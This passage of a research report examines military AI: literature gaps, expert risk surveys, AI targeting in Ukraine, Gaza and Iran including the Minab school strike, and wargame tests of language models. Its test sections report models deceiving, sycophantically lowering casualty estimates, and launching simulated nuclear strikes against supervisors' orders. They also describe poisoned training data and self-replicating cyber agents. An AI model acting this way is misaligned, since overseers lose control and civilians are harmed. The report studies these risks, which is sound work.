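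The literature is large but poorly connected. The MINT review finds it "striking" that humanitarian law plays so small a part in the papers it covers, none of which works through in detail how the law applies to a particular AI-assisted attack. Yet the article that reviews the 621 Scopus publications is about that same body of law. This is probably because, as MINT suggests, its papers come mostly from computer scientists, philosophers and policy researchers, with few international lawyers among them. An AI researcher who reads only the papers MINT covers could conclude that nobody has studied the law.

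Many papers also discuss human control, but they contain very little that an engineer could use. MINT calls it the field's most invoked and least operationalised concept. Several of the papers it reviews agree that human approval tends to become a formality when people are short of time or can't see how the system reached its answer. None of them specifies what to measure, such as how many minutes an officer needs to check a target or how often officers learn afterwards that the system was wrong. Human control is therefore neglected if measured by public tests rather than by the number of papers.

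### Is the gap in decision support and generative AI?

There is less research on AI decision support and the military use of generative AI. Maas (2023) pointed out that autonomous weapons had caused a heated debate even though most military uses of AI, such as logistics, communications, training and cyberwarfare, have little to do with "killer robots". *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that scholars have since begun to move beyond what Toni Erskine and Steven Miller call a "prevailing preoccupation" with how armed forces will use AI. More of them now ask how AI might change the norms of international politics.

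Evidence from actual use is especially scarce. The MINT review lists a 2024 paper by Kozlovski and Atay, on Israel's reported targeting systems in Gaza, as one of the few works in its collection on a real military deployment. The review describes its own lack of a proper discussion of the paper as regrettable, and attributes it to a general preference for theorising about future risks, which is more comfortable than analysing present harm. Access must be another reason for the scarcity, since researchers can't study how analysts use a targeting system without access to those analysts, though philosophers can write about responsibility without seeing one. The review also argues that researchers pay too little attention to AI agents that could plan and carry out military cyberattacks autonomously. Unlike drones, such agents could copy themselves across hacked computers and rebuild after a partial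 removal.

Governments show a similar difference. When the UN secretary-general asked for views, 73 states responded on autonomous weapons in 2024, but only 31 responded on the rest of military AI in 2025. The General Assembly resolution gave the second request a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" (quoted in Acheson, 2025).

The gap in replies is useful but limited evidence, because it measures whether foreign ministries had a position ready to send and doesn't directly measure academic research. Ministries had been discussing autonomous weapons for over ten years by then. The lower number of replies on military AI also doesn't mean that governments think the wider subject matters less. When the General Assembly voted on both subjects in December 2025, 167 states supported the resolution on military AI and 164 supported the one on autonomous weapons. The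 military AI resolution also had more than twice as many co-sponsors. Governments seem to want to discuss decision support at least as much as autonomous weapons, but fewer of them have worked out a position on it.

The evidence of neglect is stronger for decision support and generative AI than for autonomous weapons, though it rests on one literature review, the UN submissions and specialists' judgement. Nobody can say how large the gap in research is until someone runs the same search for each subject. The gap may also be shrinking, since several works this report relies on, including Blanchard and Bruun's study for SIPRI and Rosen and Anderson-Samways's memo, are recent and deal directly with decision support.

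### How large is the risk?

Whether military AI is neglected depends on how dangerous it is, so a good measure of the danger would help. The most ambitious attempt to compare AI risks is the survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

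Each expert rated a risk's severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An expert who expected little harm but saw a small chance of disaster might put 60 points on level 2, 30 on level 3 and 10 on level 5. For physical harm, level 3 means up to 99 casualties, level 4 up to a million deaths and level 5 more than a million. Financial losses above $100 billion also count as catastrophic. The experts answered once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

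| Result for "weapons and cyberattacks" | Figure |
|---|---|
| Mean severity if current practices continue | 3.49 out of 5 |
| Mean probability of catastrophic harm if current practices continue | 21% |
| Mean probability of catastrophic harm with pragmatic mitigations | 12% |
| Experts who named it among their three top concerns | 26.8% |

More experts named this category as a top concern than any other. Its severity score is the same, to two decimal places, as those of dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, the other two risks at the top of the list.

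These figures don't support the claim that autonomous weapons are among the gravest AI risks, because the experts rated drones, malware and pathogens together. One expert might answer 21% while thinking almost entirely about an engineered pandemic, and another might give the same answer while thinking about swarms of drones. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category runs from states' autonomous weapons programmes to lone actors who misuse ordinary AI tools. They kept it broad because splitting up the categories would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

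Decision support is even harder to find in the results. A case in which an officer accepts a bad AI recommendation falls under "overreliance and unsafe use", which came eighth among the experts' top concerns but only 20th by severity. That category also includes emotional dependence on chatbots, so its low severity ranking may reflect the experts' views on that more than their views on targeting.

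The panel also has limits. Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, so just 84 of the 272 rated the severity of weapons and cyberattacks. Only 12 panel members worked for governments. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes a higher probability than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. A follow-up survey with separate questions on autonomous weapons, decision support, pathogens and malware would be far more useful for deciding whether military AI needs its own category.

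### Classified research

All of these counts miss work that armed forces keep secret. A defence ministry that buys a targeting system presumably tests it, at least to see whether it works, and may find many of the failures that academics worry about. If armed forces had put 1% of their estimated 2023 AI spending into such tests, they would have spent $92 million on them. Governments also keep some research on cyberattacks and biological weapons secret, so public counts understate those subjects too. But AI companies test for cyber and biological risks and publish at least some of what they find. There is much less public work of this kind on military AI, so its share of all research is probably higher than its share of public research.

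But secret research cannot fully make up for a lack of public research. The AI Now Institute points out that companies keep their models secret and armed forces keep secret how they use them, so independent experts can't check claims about a system's accuracy. One country's classified tests also don't help another country that buys similar software. Some questions don't suit secret study by one side. For example, whether two rival command systems would drive each other towards war depends on both systems, and neither government will let the other test its own.

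The hidden work may also be less extensive than the budgets suggest. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that armed forces around the world have expressed concern that they lack the AI expertise to keep their doctrine and regulations up to date.

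## What do recent wars show about military AI?

Wars reveal some of what armed forces keep secret, because soldiers talk to journalists and commanders publicly describe new tools they are pleased with. The evidence from Ukraine, Gaza and Iran leaves no doubt that armed forces use AI to find and attack targets. The evidence is much weaker about how much the people involved decided for themselves, and most of those who know have a reason to exaggerate or play down the software's role.

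### Drones in Libya and Ukraine

The best-known early case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones and loitering munitions had pursued commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces the year before. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 among these weapons and wrote that they could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, or show that one had chosen its own target in that battle, though many newspapers took the report to describe the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said that an operator has to order each attack.

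In Ukraine, jamming is a major reason for giving drones some autonomy. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching the video from its camera, and jammers often cut the connection as the drone nears its target. Some drones can therefore guide themselves for the last stretch of flight. The pilot locks on to a vehicle on the screen, and if the picture then disappears, a computer on the drone keeps tracking the vehicle and steers into it. The drone does not meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because a person has chosen the target. But once the link is gone, the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a bus pulls up alongside the vehicle.

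Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed for Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) said that a human operator always orders the final strike. Ihor Matviyuk, director of one of the companies, Aero Center, said this is to protect civilians. He also gave a practical reason: automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged, so for now human pilots are better at the job. Matviyuk expects automatic targeting to work well in large offensives against targets in the open, and Aero Center is working to reduce the operator's role. If companies keep operators because software misses camouflaged targets, better software could lead them to remove operators without any change in the law or in anyone's principles.

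There are also claims of attacks without human approval. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had carried out a small number of autonomous strikes. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for and select targets by itself. The first claim came from a company selling the drone, and the second from a government at war with Russia. Neither source provided a record of a particular attack that outsiders could use to confirm that nobody had approved the target. In a November 2026 statement, Human Rights Watch and two other campaigning organisations cited growing reports that armed forces are testing and deploying autonomous weapons, but they did not name a case.

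Ukraine also uses decision-support software. According to the Belfer Center, Ukrainian forces combined commercial satellite images with classified intelligence in Palantir's MetaConstellation and used the results to aim long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. This use has been far less controversial than the drones, probably because the targets were Russian troop positions.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

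Israel's use of AI in Gaza is more disputed. The Israeli military has used at least two systems that generate potential targets. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. Much of what the public knows about them comes from *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call*, whose reporter Yuval Abraham interviewed Israeli intelligence officers.

In April 2024 six officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The system gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. One officer recalled that early in the war a person spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army had begun relying on Lavender's lists after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found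 about 90% of them correct.

Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, reports the other 10% as a false-positive rate that Israeli forces largely ignored. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, but nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. The figure also excludes bystanders. Abraham's sources said that for a junior militant the army had at times accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians. That limit was a human decision about proportionality, and many people would have died under it even if every name on the list had been right.

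The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Both accounts describe software that combines data about suspected militants, and a person who then reviews its output. They disagree about whether officers treated that output as a list of targets and whether the review was more than a formality. An army can have a rule requiring an independent check while its officers habitually spend 20 seconds on it. Records of how long each check took and how many names officers rejected would do much to settle the disagreement, but Israel has not released any.

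### Maven and Claude in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders have been unusually open about using AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in a video that AI tools, which he did not name, had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that he also said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

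*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on the Maven Smart System. Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one battlefield picture. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit a target and proposes a munition and a line of attack. Commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for this, and can now go from target to strike plan by clicking on one screen. After a strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said Israel's military was also using Maven.

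The White House said that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Planners had chosen many of the first day's targets in advance, so the pace of the bombing does not show how long anyone spent checking each one.

Accounts of Claude's part in this differ. According to a *Washington Post* report summarised by The Decoder, Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Military Times describes Claude itself as ranking targets "semi-autonomously" and drafting legal justifications for the strikes. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) presents Claude as an add-on to Maven, whose tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any large language model. Defense One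 relies on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* for the claim that Claude coordinates Maven's other modules and does not recommend targets directly. The New York Times (2026) likewise reported that Claude "does not directly create targets", though it works with Maven to identify points of interest.

These accounts may describe the same arrangement. When an officer types a request for the most important missile batteries in a province, other software may have already found the batteries, with Claude assembling the answer. In that case, the combined system did suggest targets, as the *Post* reported, and Joshi is right that Claude did not find them. Without a technical description from Palantir or the Pentagon, outsiders cannot tell how much of the ranking Claude did. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over terms of use.

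At the UN Security Council in November 2026, Iran's envoy accused the United States of using Maven and Claude to choose targets on the first day of the war. *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (Tehran Times, 2026) shows that the envoy cited published reports, so the accusation adds no independent evidence.

### The school in Minab

On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

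The mistake began years earlier. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall had separated it from the base since about 2016, and satellite images from 2018 show painted walls and a football pitch. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former American officials, reports that some intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a military facility. Staff loaded the entry into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

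Several checks could have caught the error. Intelligence staff keep "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Officers should also compare old entries from the Defense Intelligence Agency with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The targeting platform had alerts that repeatedly prompted users to verify old intelligence again, according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Such a review was optional, and the Pentagon had cut Centcom's team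 for this work from ten people to one.

Nobody has publicly established that AI caused the strike, and the Pentagon has confirmed very little. An officer from outside Centcom submitted a first version of the investigation in April, but as of October officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Anonymous officials are the only source for what is known about its contents, and their accounts have changed. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and pointed to human error. By September, Bloomberg's sources said investigators had found that over-reliance on AI was among the contributing factors, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images.

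The later account is compatible with the earlier one, because over-reliance is a human failing and nobody has reported that a model mistook the school for a barracks. Bloomberg's sources said that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) is more careful than NDTV's headline and concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. The AI start-up Vals later found that several language models marked the school as a target in satellite images, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) notes that this does not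 show any of them contributed to the strike.

The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg are harder to fit together. If staff relied on the software to warn them about old data and it did not, they trusted it too much. If the software did warn them and commanders overrode it, the commanders trusted it too little. Both could have happened, since the analysts who prepared the target and the commanders who approved it were different people and may have used different tools. Training people to be more sceptical of software would address only the first problem. A rule against striking any target with an unresolved warning would do more to address the second.

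In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, it held that the failure to update the database and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence". The mission did not have to settle what the software did to reach these conclusions. The duty to verify a target applies whether a person or software selected it.

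### Claimed benefits

Supporters of military AI argue that it can make war less deadly for civilians. The Belfer Center considers it plausible that AI will reduce misidentification and unintended harm. It describes systems that can detect passing civilians or symbols marking humanitarian sites and then pause an attack. Such a system might have detected the football pitch in Minab. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly changed its software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These accounts describe what the systems are meant to do, but they do not show how many lives the systems have saved.

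The available accuracy figures are discouraging. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90%. Both sets of figures are old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. They also describe software working alone, and an analyst using Maven might do better than either alone. Still, showing that AI already misidentifies fewer targets than people do would require newer field data, which armed forces have not published.

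There is better evidence that AI makes targeting faster. Cooper and Stanley both say that it greatly shortens the work, and the number of targets in Iran is at least consistent with that. But this speed may not benefit civilians, because staff could use the time saved to attack more targets instead of checking each one more carefully. In Iran, the Pentagon expanded its use of Maven after cutting the staff who checked for civilian harm, so the people whose job was to find errors like the one in Minab did not get the extra time.

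The main claim for autonomy in drones is that it helps them hit their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation in Ukraine raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. A drone that hits its target does not crash somewhere else, which may spare people nearby. But this benefit depends on having the right target. The missiles in Minab appear to have been accurate too. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge of the strike, thought they had almost certainly hit the coordinates their crews had been given.

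The evidence is also stronger for some harms than for others. The deaths in Minab and the database error are well documented. The claims about over-reliance on Maven and 20-second checks in Gaza come from anonymous officials, though in both cases several people gave similar accounts. It is plausible that AI increased total civilian deaths in either war, because it allowed armed forces to attack more targets, but nobody has measured this.

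### What battlefield cases can establish

Battlefield evidence is useful for showing that armed forces use an AI system and that people have died in attacks that involved it. It is much less useful for working out what the AI changed.

Public records rarely show how much a person decided. Cooper's statement that humans make the final decisions could describe an officer who studies a target for an hour or one who presses a button for each line on a list. Finding out would require the system's logs, which would also record who dismissed which warnings. If officers almost never rejected a recommendation, either the recommendations were excellent or the review was a formality. Checking a sample of the approved targets would show which.

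It is even harder to know what would have happened without AI. The old entry for the school existed before anyone loaded it into Maven, and outdated maps had led American forces to bomb the wrong building before. In 1999 they hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency. Without Maven, planners in 2026 might have prepared fewer targets for the first day and left Minab off the list, or had time to look at a recent photograph. They might equally have copied the old entry from the same database by hand.

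The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Investigators look into strikes that went wrong, so a target that an analyst removed because the software detected a playground would probably never reach the news. Mistakes in places without journalists or satellite coverage may not reach it either. The US House of Representatives' draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The report could establish what Maven did in that one strike, but estimating an error rate would require a similar review of a random sample of the other 13,000.

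## What do controlled tests show about AI in military decisions?

Experiments can fill some of the gaps in battlefield reports because a researcher can run the same crisis many times, change one instruction and record every choice. Since 2024, researchers have had language models play national leaders in wargames, asked them to choose targets, and measured how readily people follow a machine's advice. Nearly all the models tested are civilian products without the data, training and restrictions that an armed force might add. The results therefore show what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it would in military use.

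### Escalation in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in games where a single model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the model chose actions for every country from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model then described the consequences. The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each played ten games from a calm start, ten after an invasion and ten after a cyberattack.

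The researchers scored every action, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated early in the game, and none showed a significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's actions in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. GPT-4-Base launched them in 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." All five models are long out of date, but other researchers have reused the design.

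Rivera and colleagues warned that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025) tested this by replaying the calm scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, telling each country to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear attacks disappeared. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, cut the score by 48%. Adding a short summary of academic research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

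Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results weaken the idea that these models have a fixed tendency towards war. But if 50 words can halve escalation, a careless or hawkish prompt might increase it just as much, and few staff officers will have time to test their wording in a crisis. The experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so some of those that escalated less may simply have made concessions. The experiment used only one model, and some escalation remained under every treatment.

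*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a harsher game. In each game, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash took the roles of opposing leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals, playing against another model or itself. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

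Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of the highest escalation level it reached in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it cautious. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone testing such a system, because military staff often work against a deadline.

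The 95% figure needs more caution. Under the game's rules, the side that escalates further gains territory, and a large enough lead wins outright. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate, whatever it might advise a real government. Payne also counts every action from the level of tactical strikes upwards, including some that are threats, so the figure may overstate how often a model used a weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, which a random "accident" in the program raised to the maximum. The deadlines also came with different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot, and the sample of 21 games is small.

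The models may also have known that they were in a simulation. In one game, Claude reasoned that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", which sounds like a player describing a game. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that the crisis was simulated, but naming the countries Red and Purple was a strong hint. If the models did recognise an exercise, these experiments cannot show whether they took more risks because nothing was at stake, or fewer because they treated it as a safety test.

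*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a more troubling result from Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. In simulations, the models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not prevent this. Payne's models were allowed to use every option on the list, so their escalation was a matter of judgement, but a strike against orders is a failure of control that a cautious commander would not be enough to prevent.

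### Language models and human experts

Escalation scores are hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same crisis. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence and academia, and divided them into 48 teams. In the wargame, an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams recommended rules for opening fire, including rules for a new AI weapon. In the second half, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan their next steps. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up.

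The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The results are more mixed than Payne's summary, which says that language models were significantly more aggressive than people. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, though only to find targets. When the researchers made the models write out a discussion before deciding, their choices became more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams.

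The models sometimes reacted oddly to instructions. When the president's briefing listed three priorities (protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation), GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, although they became less likely to recommend holding fire unless attacked. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to any model's choices. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that they should, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". This would limit such a model's use to a commander who wanted to hear opposing arguments.

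The comparison has limits. The researchers asked the models to imitate a team of people rather than give their own best advice. The human players faced no real danger, and the group leaned towards an American view of the crisis. The game has no correct answer by design, so a model that differs from the experts is not necessarily wrong.

### Targets and the law of war

Researchers have a clearer standard when they test models against the legal limits on targeting. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and counted how often the models chose to strike civilian objects. All three did, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. Drinkall argues that when an armed force chooses a model, it also chooses how much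 legal and moral risk to accept.

The models also became more tolerant of civilian harm as a conflict went on. Drinkall's average score for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test made up of separate, single questions would miss this drift. However, the models chose from a fixed list that included civilian targets, and a real headquarters could remove many of those targets with a no-strike list. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

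In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. Experts in military law checked each scenario. The legal problems included human shields, cultural sites and infrastructure with both civilian and military uses. The study measured how often a model's recommendations were lawful when a legal limit applied. The leading closed models mostly stayed within the law, but small models designed for portable hardware broke it at rates approaching 70%.

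This gap matters because the most capable models run in data centres. A unit whose communications are jammed, as they often are in Ukraine, might have to rely on a small model on its own equipment. Engineers can shrink a larger model by storing its numbers less precisely, but Li and colleagues found that this sharply reduced performance. Performance also fell when they removed information from the scenarios, in steps from 20% to 80%.

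Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it answered made violations less likely. Xu and colleagues found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic behaviour, but they tested a different kind of failure. Reasoning may help a model identify when a legal limit applies without making it more likely to follow an order.

Accounts of old battles may be in a model's training data, so Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that a model appeared to have memorised. Their more rigorous check works only on open models, and memorisation could therefore explain part of the closed models' advantage. The scenarios also give the model the relevant facts in writing, but a model with perfect legal judgement could still have recommended the strike on the school in Minab if it had relied on the outdated database entry.

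### How people respond to advice

Most of these tests treat the model's choice as final, so they cannot show how people respond to a decision-support system's advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether it was right. Some rounds included no advice.

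When participants received advice, they changed their answer 23% of the time. Among those advised by an AI, people who knew least about the technology switched in an estimated 20% of cases. The rate peaked at 25% for people with some background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people defer to it more than they would with none. But switching is a poor measure of automation bias, because people also switch when the advice is good.

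Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring the bias. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The trials counted include those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

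Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This is probably an overestimate. They say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number of easy rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice. If the 516 include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, then cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting good advice.

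Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both cost lives. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft and crews relied on the automated settings, leading to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the opposite case of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system. Simply teaching operators to distrust software would therefore replace some errors with others.

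The cadets' result is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered for the study, knew more about AI and were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and many people had started using chatbots in between. The adjusted figures account for some of these differences but not all.

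Conditions in a targeting cell also differ greatly from those in an online survey. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which is a safeguard, whereas an analyst may see the software's recommendation first. They each judged ten aircraft rather than hundreds of targets in a shift, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gave no warning. Some American staff reportedly expected the Maven system to flag outdated intelligence, which could lead to this kind of error.

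Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation can cause the same harm even when its staff are unbiased, if its procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy justifies.

### How a recommendation becomes corrupted

A recommendation can also be wrong before anyone reads it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several technical failures that researchers have observed in experiments with advanced models and that could plausibly affect military systems. Suppose an army uses software to find mobile missile launchers:

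- **Poisoned data:** Before the war, an enemy slips mislabelled images into the data that engineers use to train the model. The software learns to treat a common type of bus as a launcher. It may still pass its tests if few of the test images show that bus.
- **Misleading inputs:** The model works as intended, but the enemy parks a decoy in a field and transmits false radar signals beside it. The software recommends a strike on the decoy, or on a house next to it.
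- **Flattery of the operator:** An officer who is eager to attack asks whether the civilian risk is acceptable. The model gives a lower casualty estimate than it would have given to a neutral question. Researchers call this sycophancy.
- **Poor generalisation:** Developers trained the model to make recommendations that fit existing doctrine. It does well against a regular army and then fails against fighters who launch rockets from farm trucks.

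Human review works better against some of these failures than others. An analyst with a second, independent source has a fair chance of spotting a decoy. Poisoned data is harder to catch because the software may make the same mistake with high confidence every time. Flattery undermines the review itself because the software changes its estimate to suit the person who is supposed to check it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that people who rely on such tools for long enough may lose the ability to make the assessments themselves.

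### False alarms when targets are rare

Software with none of these faults can still produce more wrong targets than right ones. Suppose an army uses software to find the 1,000 combatants in a city of 100,000 people. If the software flags 90% of the combatants and 1% of the other 99,000 people, its list will contain 900 combatants and 990 other people, so only about 48% of the names will be correct.

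The result depends heavily on how rare the combatants are and on the rate of false alarms:

| Combatants among 100,000 people | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 50,000 | 1% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |

The last row shows how a test can mislead. If developers test the software on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, 99% of its flags will be correct. When the same software searches the whole city with the same error rates, most of its flags are wrong. The 90% accuracy that Israeli officers reported for Lavender was the share of checked names that were correct, not the share of combatants the system found.

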